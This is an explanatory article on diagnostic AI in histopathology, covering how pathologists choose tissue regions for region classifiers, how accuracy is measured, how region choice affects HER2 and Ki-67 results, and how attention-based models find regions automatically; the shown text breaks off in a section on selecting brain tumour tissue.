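# Diagnostic AI for tissue regions chosen by a pathologist: use in the clinic, deferral to experts and responsibility

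## From biopsy to signed report, and what a region classifier adds

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue. A pathologist, the doctor who specialises in this work, examines the slices under a microscope or on a screen and writes a report that guides the patient's treatment. Many laboratories now scan their glass slides, and computer models can then analyse the images. Some of these models, called region classifiers, take one small part of a scanned slide, usually one that a pathologist has picked, and suggest a diagnosis for it.

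A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a complete glass slide. A region of interest, or region, is a part of that image that a pathologist or program has chosen for closer reading or analysis. A tile is a small square that software cuts from the image, usually on a regular grid, for a model to process. A case is all the slides and clinical information used to write one patient's report.

### From the needle to the signed report

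Geaney, O'Reilly and colleagues (2023) found in *Translation of tissue-based artificial intelligence into clinical practice* that most approved AI products for pathology served prostate or breast cancer, so a prostate biopsy is a good example. A urologist uses ultrasound to guide a hollow needle into the prostate and takes out thin cylinders of tissue called cores. The needle used in *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling* had a 15 mm notch, which limits the length of a core. A case usually has 12 to 18 cores, according to Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*.

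*The PAR dataset* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at a hospital in Erbil, Iraq, and the steps are much the same elsewhere. Formalin fixes the tissue, which stops decay and preserves its structure. Laboratory staff draw out the water with alcohol, clear the tissue with a solvent and embed it in a block of paraffin wax. They cut slices 3 to 4 micrometres thick from several depths in the block and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes, which colour cell nuclei blue and most other tissue pink. A scanner then photographs each slide, in this case at about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel.

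The pathologist searches the slide at low magnification for anything out of place and zooms in on what looks suspicious. In *Computational Pathology*, Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023) explain that close reading of a small biopsy works like a decision tree, in which the pathologist identifies the type of tissue, then the abnormality, then its degree. The pathologist then checks the remaining tissue for a second diagnosis. Saraf and colleagues put the reporting time for a prostate case at 20 minutes to more than an hour.

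When the standard stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can ask for deeper cuts from the same block or for immunohistochemistry, extra staining that marks chosen proteins. In the prostate, one common stain marks basal cells, which surround benign glands but are missing from cancerous ones. Another marks AMACR, an enzyme that cancer cells tend to produce in excess. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, found that pathologists at three English hospitals ordered immunohistochemistry in 26%, 39% and 40% of cases before the hospitals introduced any AI. At one hospital, 8% of cases went to at least one other pathologist for an opinion, while another hospital routinely has every case re-reported.

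Sign-out is the pathologist's formal authorisation of the report. At these hospitals, it came on average five and a half to twelve and a half days after the specimen arrived in the laboratory. Pathologists can have spent very little of that time reading slides. After sign-out, the specialists involved meet to decide whether to offer the patient treatment or active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and putting off surgery or radiotherapy.

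That decision leans heavily on the grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the Gleason system, which gives each area of tumour a pattern number according to how far its glands have lost their normal form. Biopsy reports use patterns 3, 4 and 5. The Gleason score joins two numbers, with the predominant pattern first, so 4 + 3 describes a tumour that is mostly pattern 4. The scores fall into five Grade Groups:

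| Grade Group | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 (least aggressive) | 3 + 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 |
| 5 (most aggressive) | 4 + 5, 5 + 4, 5 + 5 |

Pathologists often disagree about grades. In the Erbil collection, one experienced general pathologist placed 41 of 339 slides in Grade Group 5, and a second placed 86 of 337 in that group. Such disagreement affects any model trained on these labels or scored against them.

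### Why the diagnosis belongs to the case

One small focus of cancer in one core makes the whole case a cancer case, so a single region can be enough to show that a patient has cancer. A benign report covers all the tissue on all the slides, so it can't be based on one region alone.

Grading has a similar difficulty because the score depends on the proportions of each pattern. If a core holds mostly pattern 3 tumour with a smaller patch of pattern 4, the correct score is 3 + 4, Grade Group 2. But a pathologist who selects only the pattern 4 patch gives the model an image whose correct score is 4 + 4, Grade Group 4. The model could therefore grade the region correctly and still produce the wrong grade for the patient.

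A pathology report depends partly on information that isn't in the image. Hosseini and colleagues describe the final diagnosis as a synthesis of the naked-eye examination of the specimen, the microscopy and the patient's clinical information. Browning and colleagues' cases include cancers that pathologists left ungraded after hormone therapy or brachytherapy (radiation from implanted sources). A model given only a tissue region lacks this treatment history.

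### Why many models accept only part of a slide

*Computational Pathology for Brain Disorders* (2023) gives an example of a slide measuring 82,432 by 80,640 pixels, or about 6.6 billion pixels for a piece of glass roughly 18 mm square. *A self-supervised framework for learning whole slide representations* (2024) gives an upper range of 150,000 pixels a side. A typical slide scanned at the lower of the two usual magnifications compresses to 1 or 2 gigabytes, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026). The file stores the image at several resolutions, stacked like a pyramid, so that a viewer loads only the part and zoom level on the screen.

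The example slide would fill 132,480 squares of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models. Shrinking the slide would remove detail that many diagnoses depend on. In a thumbnail 1,024 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 18 micrometres of tissue, more than the width of a typical cell nucleus. Models that accept many tiles at once also have limits. Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* a maximum of 125 tiles of 896 by 896 pixels for MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google. At full resolution, those tiles would cover about 1.5% of the example slide, although much of any slide is bare glass.

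Developers can get around this in two ways. They can cut the slide into tiles, run the model on each and combine the results into one answer for the slide. *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022) surveys this approach. Or they can build a model that reads a single region supplied by someone else.

### Who searches, who interprets and who signs

The choice between those designs changes the division of labour in the laboratory. A further arrangement removes the pathologist from some cases altogether.

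| Arrangement | Who searches | Who interprets | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region classifier | Pathologist | Model suggests a diagnosis for the region; pathologist decides | Pathologist |
| Whole-slide tool | Model and pathologist | Model marks suspicious areas and may suggest a grade; pathologist decides | Pathologist |
| Autonomous reporting | Model | Model, for the cases it may report | No pathologist, for those cases |

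*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that answer questions about tissue images, using 300 cases from six countries. The pathologist who contributed each case chose its regions, decided which of them went with each question, and wrote the reference answers. The models also received a low-resolution overview of the slides, but the pathologist, who knew the diagnosis, had already found the diagnostic tissue for them. Scores from such a test therefore measure how well models interpret selected tissue and give little information about how well they can find it.

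Whole-slide tools are more familiar than region classifiers in clinical prostate work. Paige Prostate, which Browning and colleagues studied, analyses whole slides, flags suspicious tissue and suggests a Grade Group. Ibex Prostate Detect, which US regulators have cleared, gives case-level and slide-level alerts and a heat map of suspicious areas, according to CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*. Browning and colleagues advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue, because those who rely heavily on Paige Prostate could miss a cancer that it failed to flag.

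The clearest description of autonomous reporting comes from radiology. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* describes "rule-out" AI for MRI scans, in which a threshold on the model's uncertainty determines which cases can be reported automatically. The aim is to reduce workload, since decision support may give the radiologist a second opinion, but the radiologist still reads every case. Autonomous reporting was still the exception in tissue pathology when Geaney and colleagues reviewed the approved products in 2023. Most products were meant to assist pathologists, partly because the profession was reluctant to be replaced and partly because the results still needed a pathologist's supervision.

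### The workflow gap

A region classifier runs after the pathologist has searched the tissue and chosen a region. It therefore doesn't save the pathologist the search, and it can't catch regions the pathologist missed, because they are never submitted to it.

In their review, *Applications of machine and deep learning to thyroid cytology and histopathology*, Slabaugh, Beltran and colleagues (2023) warn that a pathologist may have to identify the input regions by hand to use some thyroid models in practice. In one of the studies they cover, two senior pathologists selected the regions from 610 samples, and the researchers trained their network on one image patch from each. The reviewers think systems that need less human intervention, such as those that find informative regions automatically, would relieve clinical workloads more.

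The importance of this gap depends on how often pathologists miss cancer. The company behind Ibex Prostate Detect claims that its tool found missed cancers at a rate of 13% in a series of patients whose biopsies had first been called benign. Other laboratories may miss more or fewer, but a region classifier would have found these cancers only if a pathologist had suspected the right area.

A laboratory also cannot simply feed the model unselected tissue. Buckley and colleagues gave region-level chat models either a thumbnail of the slide or 30 random patches, and asked them to choose among 30 cancer types. One of the models, Patho-R1, scored 5.0% with the thumbnail and 5.4% with the patches, where guessing would give 3.3%. The test did not include regions chosen by a pathologist, so part of the failure may be due to the models themselves. Still, it provides no evidence that a region model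 can work without a person to choose the region.

That leaves help with interpretation, and there is some reason to think this is useful. In one phase of Browning and colleagues' study, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the output of Paige Prostate. After seeing it, they changed 21 of 386 reports, and 19 of those changes were to the grade of a cancer they had already found. The other two changed a benign diagnosis, and in one of them the pathologist had already seen a tiny focus and was inclined to call it benign. These pathologists specialised in urological pathology and probably miss less than most. The result also doesn't carry over directly to region classifiers, because Paige Prostate could use the whole case for grading. But it suggests that a region classifier could be useful when a pathologist has found something, is unsure what it is, and is about to order another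 stain or ask a colleague.

### Measuring accuracy

Most claims about these tools rest on a few measures calculated from a table of counts. The counts below are Browning and colleagues' results for Paige Prostate at one hospital, in the phase when pathologists could consult the tool at any time. "Positive" means cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation, a cluster of suspicious glands without enough evidence to diagnose cancer.

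| | Final report positive | Final report benign |
|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 267 | 7 |
| Tool negative | 2 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the tool flags (267 of 269, or 99.3%), and specificity is the share of benign cases that it leaves unflagged (60 of 67, or 89.6%). A pathologist reading the tool's output needs to know how far to trust it, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (267 of 274, or 97.4%), and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are benign (60 of 62, or 96.8%).

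Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. Four in five of these cases were positive. If only one in five were, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 70%. A tool that performs well in a cancer centre can therefore produce many more false alarms per correct positive result where the disease is less common.

All four figures also depend on the reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as the truth. Here it was the final report, which pathologists wrote with the tool's output available. If the tool swayed a pathologist towards a wrong diagnosis, its answer would be counted as correct in the table. In the earlier phase, when pathologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output, specificity at the same hospital was only 59% (23 of 39). Browning and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of benign cases,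 though the confidence intervals for the two phases don't overlap.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the table, the tool and the report agree on 327 of 336 cases, or 97.3%. Most cases are positive in both, so they would agree on 69.0% by chance, and kappa is 0.91. Kappa is much lower for grading. Browning and colleagues cite 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between urological specialists.

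For grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small errors less than large ones. The choice of weights can change how well a tool appears to perform. Saraf and colleagues compared their model's Grade Groups with an expert consensus and obtained a kappa of 0.53 without weights and 0.87 with the weights that penalised small errors least. Kappa doesn't measure the direction of errors, and of 109 malignant slides, the model graded 47 too high and 5 too low. It graded 16 of the 24 Grade Group 2 slides as Grade Group 3, and in Browning and colleagues' hospitals that difference could decide whether a patient was offered surveillance.

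## Choosing the region by hand

Researchers have recorded pathologists searching digital slides, mostly of breast biopsies, and drawing a box around the region they chose. The recordings suggest that pathologists nearly always look at the important tissue but quite often draw the box somewhere else.

### How pathologists search a slide

A slide viewer can log the pathologist's search from low to high magnification. The screen shows one rectangle of the slide at a time, called the viewport, and the software records its position, magnification and how long it stays there.

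In *Digital Pathology*, Mercan used these logs to identify the tissue that held a pathologist's attention. A view counted if the pathologist stayed on it for more than two seconds, zoomed in further than in the views just before and after it, or moved by less than 100 pixels without changing magnification. The method is cheap, but a viewport can cover a lot of tissue and the log doesn't show which part the pathologist was looking at. An eye tracker follows the pathologist's gaze and so gives a finer record, but it costs more.

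Mercan's logs came from digiPATH, a research project in which 87 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, for 5,220 readings in all. Some pathologists, called "scanners", kept to one magnification and worked their way across the slide. Others, called "drillers", picked a spot, zoomed in, zoomed out and moved on. Scanning took longer and made no difference to accuracy, so a laboratory has little reason to prescribe either style. Pathologists who zoomed in more tended to report a more serious diagnosis than the expert panel had. The zooming may not have caused this, since a pathologist worried about a group of cells will take a closer look.

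Experience seems to affect where readers look on a slide. *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study with seven physicians and ten slides, found that less expert readers spent more of their attention on eye-catching areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. In *Integrating Human Expertise and Multi-Modal AI in Digital Pathology*, Ghezloo (2024) found that pathologists who spent longer on the critical region of a skin biopsy more often diagnosed it correctly. Ghezloo then used viewing logs to train a model that finds regions.

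### Where pathologists drew the box

Researchers need reference regions to judge whether a pathologist has chosen well. Three experienced breast pathologists read all 240 digiPATH slides separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis for each slide and on the regions that supported it. They agreed on 428 regions, according to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, which means that many slides had more than one.

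Of the 87 participants, 44 also marked a region of their own. Nagarkar, Mercan and colleagues (2016), in *Region of Interest Identification and Diagnostic Agreement in Breast Pathology*, compared these regions with the panel's. They left out the benign slides, which often had no particular abnormality to mark, and kept 180 slides and 1,972 readings. Their measure was:

overlap = (area of the pathologist's region that lies inside the panel's region / area of the pathologist's region) × 100%

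A small box entirely inside a large panel region therefore scores 100%, even if it leaves out most of that region. The average score was 66%, but it varied widely by diagnosis. Atypia is abnormal growth that falls short of cancer, and in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts.

| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Average overlap | Readings with the panel's diagnosis when overlap was zero |
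|---|---|---|---|
| Atypia | 871 | 51% | 40% |
| DCIS | 859 | 73% | about 50% |
| Invasive cancer | 242 | 93% | 75% |

Pathologists whose chosen region overlapped more with the panel's were more likely to reach the panel's diagnosis. The median overlap was 89% when the diagnoses agreed and 53% when they didn't. For DCIS, agreement rose from about half with no overlap to 82% or more with any overlap. For invasive cancer, it rose from 75% to over 91%, although very few readings of invasive cancer had no overlap. For atypia, agreement rose more gradually. Pathologists often disagree about atypia even when looking at the same cells, so choosing the right region helps less.

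This does not prove that a bad choice of region causes a wrong diagnosis, because hard slides make both choosing the region and diagnosing it harder. Average overlap was 85% on slides for which the participants had used fewer than four different diagnostic terms between them, and 54% on slides with eight or more. The link remained after statistical adjustment for difficulty and other factors, but the diagnosis may have determined the region in many of these readings. The pathologists marked the region that supported their diagnosis, so a pathologist who had wrongly settled on atypia would mark whatever looked most atypical. Nagarkar and colleagues add that careful pathologists may both draw tighter boxes and apply the diagnostic criteria more strictly.

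Eye tracking helps to distinguish the areas pathologists look at from the regions they choose. In *From Image to Diagnosis*, Brunyé, Balla and colleagues (2023) tracked the gaze of 70 trainees and 20 qualified pathologists, who each read 14 slides from the same collection. The readers drew a region, described what was in it and gave a diagnosis.

| What the reader did | Share of 1,075 readings |
|---|---|
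| Looked at the critical region | 94% |
| Drew a region that overlapped it | 68% |
| Correctly described the features in their own region | 64% |
| Reached the panel's diagnosis | 44% |

The slides were difficult, with atypia or DCIS in ten of the 14, so the 44% is a poor guide to accuracy in daily work. The threshold for having looked at a region was also low, at a single glance of 80 milliseconds. Even so, the figures are fairly good evidence of where readers went wrong. In 348 readings the drawn region missed the critical one completely, and in 287 of those (82%) the reader had looked at the critical region and then marked something else.

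Failures of search were more common in early research on chest X-rays, where radiologists had never looked at the lung nodule in about 30% of their errors, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. In the breast study the share can't have been higher than about 10%, because 607 readings ended in a wrong diagnosis and readers never looked at the critical region in only 63 readings overall. Brunyé and colleagues suggest that the coloured stain draws the eye to abnormal tissue. Their readers could also zoom and take as long as they liked.

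Brunyé and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between overlap with the critical region and a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.67), which seems to contradict Nagarkar and colleagues. A correct description of the features had a very strong link (odds ratio 10.7). But the interval is compatible with a modest effect of overlap, and the counts also suggest one. Among readings with a correct description, 65% ended in the right diagnosis when the region overlapped the critical one and 54% when it didn't. Unlike Nagarkar and colleagues, Brunyé and colleagues tested mostly trainees and kept the benign slides. The most likely explanation for both studies' results is that the choice of region matters somewhat and that interpretation matters more. This is mildly encouraging for region classifiers, which are meant to help with interpretation.

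### When the choice of region changes the result

For some tests the region affects the result directly, because the result is a count or ratio taken from the chosen tissue. In breast cancer, for example, some tumours carry extra copies of the HER2 gene, and patients with these tumours can receive the drug trastuzumab. To test for this, the laboratory stains the gene and a marker on the same chromosome, and counts both signals in the nuclei of tumour cells. A high ratio of gene to marker means the tumour is HER2-positive.

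Hossain, Shahriar and colleagues (2023), in *Region of interest (ROI) selection using vision transformer for automatic analysis*, scored two cancerous regions from the same patient at 5.35 and 1.58. In the rest of their data, every score of 2.14 or above counted as positive and every score of 1.81 or below as negative, so the choice between these two regions could decide whether the patient is offered the drug.

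The two regions together scored 4.53. Their unweighted average is 3.47, so the high-scoring region must have had about 78% of the weight, presumably because it contributed more of the counted signals. Combining regions is safer than relying on one, but the result still depends on how large the pathologist draws each one.

Hossain and colleagues also had two users choose regions for the same 12 cases and ran the same scoring software on both sets. The HER2 status differed in five cases, in one of which the scores were 4.26 and 1.45. One user's regions gave 11 positive results and the other's gave eight, so chance alone would produce a match 64% of the time, but the results matched in only 58% of cases (Cohen's kappa −0.15). Twelve cases are far too few to estimate how often users' results would differ in practice, and Hossain and colleagues had an interest in showing the weakness of manual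 selection because they were proposing an automatic method. But since the software was the same for both users, the differences must come from the regions.

Counts of dividing cells have the same weakness, because these cells tend to cluster, and a field with many of them can give a much higher figure than the tumour as a whole. Pathologists count mitoses, which are dividing cells, within a fixed area of tumour. They also stain for Ki-67, a protein that cells make when they are dividing or preparing to divide, and report the percentage of tumour nuclei that take up the stain.

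The World Health Organization's grading of neuroendocrine tumours of the gut, which grow from hormone-producing cells, uses both counts. A grade 1 tumour has fewer than 2 mitoses per 2 mm² and a Ki-67 score below 3%. Grade 2 extends to 20 on either measure. Here is how the choice of field could play out in one tumour, with invented counts:

| | Busiest field | All the tumour sampled |
|---|---|---|
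| Mitoses | 5 in 2 mm² | 8 in 10 mm², or 1.6 per 2 mm² |
| Ki-67 | 30 of 500 nuclei, or 6% | 45 of 2,000 nuclei, or 2.25% |
| Grade from these figures | 2 | 1 |

The counts in both columns are correct. The grading scheme deals with the difference by specifying where to count. Pathologists take the Ki-67 score from the area with the most staining and average the mitoses over 10 mm². If the two measures give different grades, the higher grade applies, so this tumour would be grade 2. A model that counts perfectly would still give the wrong grade if the pathologist gave it a typical field for Ki-67.

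### What the pathologist and the model find together

Suppose that pathologists select the lesion in 90% of cases and that the model names it correctly in 95% of those. The two together find:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

Out of 1,000 lesions, the model never receives 100 and misclassifies 45. A better model could reduce only the 45, so even a perfect one would correctly identify just 90% of the lesions unless pathologists changed how they select regions.

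The model can correct a pathologist's misreading of a selected region. If a pathologist draws a box around a suspicious gland but thinks it's benign, the model may classify it as cancer and prompt another look. It can't do this for a gland outside every box, and a correct "benign" result for the wrong region could even reassure a pathologist who had doubts about the slide. The pathologist may also overrule the model when it is wrong, so 85.5% is the performance of the selection and the model together, not the accuracy of the signed report.

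The multiplication is only valid if the 95% comes from the lesions that pathologists really do select. Developers often measure accuracy on regions that experts chose with the diagnosis already in mind, which can inflate the score. The two rates also rise and fall together, because a faint or unusual lesion is both harder for a pathologist to spot and harder for a model to name. The invented figures below split the same 1,000 lesions into easy and hard ones:

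| | Lesions | Selected | Named correctly | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 750 | 94% |
| Hard | 200 | 140 | 105 | 53% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 855 | 85.5% |

The total is the same as before, but nearly half of the hard lesions are lost. The overall rate would also fall in a hospital that sees more hard lesions, even if neither the pathologists nor the model had got worse. To know how a tool will perform, a laboratory should therefore record selection and classification separately and look at the difficult diagnoses on their own.

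### What a person adds

There are still good reasons to let a pathologist choose the region. Pathologists are good at finding tissue (94% in the eye-tracking study). They already have to search the whole slide before signing a benign report, so drawing a box adds fairly little work when the model needs only one or two regions.

The pathologist also knows the patient's history, which can affect what tissue is worth testing. For example, benign glands can look cancerous after radiotherapy, and a pathologist who knows about the treatment can allow for this when choosing the region.

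A pathologist can also avoid tissue that is unfit for analysis. Hossain and colleagues list folds, tears, air bubbles, blur and heavy pigment deposits among the faults that make models perform inconsistently on whole slides. In HER2 testing, the pathologist selects invasive cancer on the standard stain, where the tissue's structure is clear. Software then copies the coordinates to the gene-stained slide, where much of that structure is hard to see.

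Most importantly, a pathologist can keep the input close to the model's training data. A simple classifier with four categories of breast tissue will return one of the four for any input, including a lymph node or a patch of bare glass. A pathologist who knows what the model is for won't submit such regions.

Pathologists select regions most reliably in the cases where they least need help with the diagnosis. In the digiPATH readings, average overlap with the panel's region was 93% for invasive cancer, which pathologists rarely misdiagnose, and 51% for atypia, which they often misdiagnose. Part of the gap reflects real disagreement about which tissue counts as atypical, so searching the slide better wouldn't close it completely.

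### What a selection protocol has to fix

If two pathologists can get different results from the same slide and model, the laboratory has to treat region selection as part of the test and write down how to do it. The rules used in research studies offer a starting point. Nagarkar and colleagues allowed each participant one rectangle per slide, drawn around the features that best supported the diagnosis. Each side could be at most 8,603 pixels, or about 2 mm at the scanner's resolution of 0.23 micrometres per pixel. The expert panel could choose several regions of any size. For skin biopsies, *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns* describes a panel that agreed on a single rectangle per case.

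Routine use needs more detail than this:

| Choice | What the protocol should state | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | A minimum and maximum per slide, and how to combine several answers | Pathologists submit very different numbers of regions for similar cases |
| Size | Limits in millimetres of tissue | The answer changes when someone moves or resizes the box slightly |
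| Magnification | The pixel size that the developer used in training | Results shift after a change of scanner or export setting |
| Worst or typical area | One rule for each test | The model's grades run consistently above or below the signed reports |
| Second selector | Which cases need one, and that this person sees neither the first box nor the model's answer | Two pathologists agree on the diagnosis, but their regions give different results |
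| Log | Every region and every answer, including the discarded ones | The log holds exactly one region per case, and the model always agrees with the report |

Every extra region adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly flags 5% of benign regions, and the laboratory treats a case as suspicious when any region is flagged, a case with five benign regions has about a 23% chance of a false alarm if the errors are independent (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance will be lower if the regions resemble each other, because the model will tend to wrongly flag all of them or none.

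The region's size and magnification need to be set together. If software shrinks a 2 mm square to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers almost 9 micrometres and most nuclei become dots. At full resolution, the same 224 pixels cover only about 50 micrometres, enough to show a few cells but not the structure of a duct. A model trained at one of these scales cannot be assumed to work at the other.

Whether the pathologist should choose the worst or the typical area depends on the diagnostic question. Choosing the worst area makes sense for detecting cancer, but it can raise the grade in Gleason scoring, which depends on proportions. Tests such as Ki-67 may have their own rule for choosing the area, which the protocol should follow.

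Having a second person choose a region in every case would take a lot of time, so a laboratory could do this only for results near a treatment threshold and a random sample of the rest. The second person should choose a new region instead of only checking the first. In the HER2 comparison, a second person who only checked the first box would agree that it contains cancer but would not learn that another part of the tumour scores 1.58.

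The log should record who drew each box, its coordinates and magnification, the time, the model's version and answer, and whether the pathologist had already written down a diagnosis. Nagarkar and colleagues' viewer made participants draw a region before they could complete a case, but nobody checked that the region supported the final diagnosis or even contained breast tissue. A busy pathologist who is required to draw a box may well draw it anywhere. A laboratory can catch this by reviewing a few logged regions each month. The log will also help if someone later has to establish who was at fault for a badly chosen region.

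The log's most important use is to expose repeated selection. Suppose a pathologist believes that a cancer is benign, and the model correctly classifies it as cancer on 90% of the possible boxes around it. If the pathologist keeps adjusting the box, the chance of getting at least one "benign" answer in five attempts is up to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). An honest pathologist may do this because it's easy to believe that the first box was badly placed. Repeated selection appears in the log as a run of overlapping boxes on the same slide within a few minutes, which stops as soon as the model returns "benign". The protocol can prevent it by making the first answer count and requiring a written reason for any repeat.

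If nobody selected a lesion, the logged boxes alone won't show that it was missed. To find such lesions, the laboratory has to start from cases in which a colleague's second report or a later specimen revealed something new, and check whether any logged box covered it.

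## Finding the regions automatically

Software that searches the slide could find lesions that a pathologist overlooks and choose regions by the same rule for every patient. Researchers have built several kinds of region finder. Some find large tumours fairly well, but there is much less evidence on how often they miss small ones.

### From the scan to the case

Most region finders work through a similar sequence, and a lesion can disappear at any point in it.

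| Step | What the software does | How it can lose a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check | Rejects slides or areas with blur, folds or poor staining | Blurred tumour passes the check and then scores as normal |
| Separating tissue from glass | Marks the pixels that contain tissue | Pale or fatty tissue looks like bare glass |
| Tiling | Cuts the tissue into squares at one or more magnifications | A small lesion straddles two tiles and fills neither |
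| Scoring | Gives each tile a number for how relevant it looks | The lesion scores just below the threshold |
| Merging | Joins neighbouring high-scoring tiles into regions | The software discards a lone tile as noise |
| Ranking | Orders the regions and passes on the top few | Ten regions from a large tumour push out a second, smaller one |
| Combining slides | Brings together the regions from the whole case | The software never opens the slide that matters |

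Later steps can't recover a lesion that an earlier step discarded. If each of the seven steps independently kept 98% of lesions, the whole sequence would keep only 87% (0.98⁷).

Even separating tissue from glass can go wrong. Buckley and colleagues ran a standard program for this on 196 slides of healthy tissue and 200 prostate slides, and it failed on eight (2%). They dropped those slides from their test, which is normal in research. At that rate, a laboratory that scans 500 slides a day would have about ten failures daily, and someone would have to look at them.

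The number of tiles per slide depends on their size and magnification. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025), in *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology*, counted an average of 1,020 tissue tiles per slide, each 896 pixels wide. Tiles 224 pixels wide would have given 16 times as many.

Combining slides is the least developed step. Most of the systems below take one slide at a time, so someone must choose the slide first. *PlanPath* (2026) describes an exception that selects among a patient's slides according to the question, gathers evidence from each and combines the findings. Its developers tested it on questions about kidney and stomach cancer. These tests still differ considerably from a routine case, in which no one has yet posed a question and every slide needs to be assessed.

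### Learning from outlines

Region finders differ mainly in how they score the tiles, which depends on the training data available to their developers. The most direct approach is segmentation. Pathologists trace the tumour on a set of slides, and developers train a network to label each pixel as inside or outside the outline. On a new slide, the network produces a map that resembles a pathologist's tracing.

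The map has a clear meaning, and anyone can check it against fresh outlines. Researchers usually do so with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × area in both regions / (area of the model's region + area of the expert's region)

A score of 1 means that the two regions match exactly, and 0 means that they don't touch.

The drawback is that an expert has to spend time tracing regions on every training slide. The resulting model is also limited to the kinds of tissue in those slides. Buckley and colleagues mention a system called Pathology-CoT whose trained region selector works only on lymph nodes.

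### Learning from slide labels

Laboratories have many slides with a diagnosis but few with outlined regions. Multiple instance learning uses the diagnoses by treating each slide as a bag of tiles with a single label. If the label is "cancer", at least one tile contains cancer, but nobody has marked which.

First, an encoder, which is a network already trained on large numbers of tissue images, turns each tile k into a list of numbers, hₖ. A widely used form of the method then calculates a weight for each tile and adds up the tiles:

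eₖ = w · tanh(V hₖ)

aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ

The first line gives each tile a raw score, using a matrix V and a vector w. The second turns the raw scores into weights, called attention, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the slide. The third computes the attention-weighted sum z, a single list of numbers that represents the whole slide. A final layer predicts the slide's label from z, and training adjusts V, w and the final layer to make that prediction more accurate.

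The weights let the model respond to a small lesion. In a plain average of 2,000 tiles, one cancerous tile would make up 0.05% of the total, but with an attention weight of 0.4 it makes up 40%.

Developers often colour each tile by its weight to produce an attention map. The map can closely resemble a map of the cancer, so its brightest tiles can seem like good inputs for a region classifier.

### Why high attention doesn't prove relevance

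Attention measures how much a tile contributes to the sum, but the contribution can count for or against cancer. If the final layer is linear, the slide's cancer score is the sum of each tile's attention multiplied by that tile's own score (plus a constant, left out here). This invented slide has only four tiles:

| Tile | Attention | Tile's own cancer score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign gland | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
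| Cancerous gland | 0.35 | +4 | +1.40 |
| Connective tissue | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fat | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.95, which correctly points to cancer. But the brightest tile on the attention map is the benign gland, which lowered the score. A program that submitted only the brightest tile would send the classifier the wrong tissue.

The weights also have to add up to 1 on every slide, so even a benign slide has a brightest tile. The colouring can exaggerate this. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 within each slide before drawing its maps. This is a reasonable way to show a pattern, but it gives some tile on every slide the hottest colour. Pathologists reviewed the maps, which the paper treated as qualitative evidence because the training labels applied only to whole slides.

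A model can also predict the label for the wrong reason. If pathologists at one hospital tend to put an ink dot beside a tumour before scanning, a model could learn to give ink high attention. It would do well on that hospital's slides but fail where nobody uses ink.

Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, tested whether the tiles that attention selects support the prediction. When they kept only the selected tiles, macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, fell by 0.078. When they removed only those tiles, the prediction barely changed. This second result is not very worrying on slides with a large tumour, because hundreds of other tumour tiles remain. If the tumour were a single small focus, the same result would mean that the model had based its answer on something else.

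Li and Su therefore trained models to select tiles that are both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. Across 81 combinations of model and dataset, removing the selected tiles then damaged the prediction two to four times as much. The selection therefore reflects the model's reasoning more faithfully, but that reasoning can still be medically wrong.

We can only know whether a map finds disease by comparing it with tissue that experts have marked. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) shows this comparison for a slide from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides with and without spread from breast cancer. None of the attention methods it compares fully located the cancer.

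### Choosing brain tissue for a molecular test

Attention-based models do better when training includes some information about location. In *AI-based selection of tumor regions for genomic profiling in neuropathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built one for gliomas, a group of brain tumours. A laboratory usually takes tissue for molecular tests from one region, often with a punch 1 to 3 mm wide. Tumour cells can make up 5% to 95% of the tissue, so a badly placed punch can miss a treatable mutation or give no usable result.

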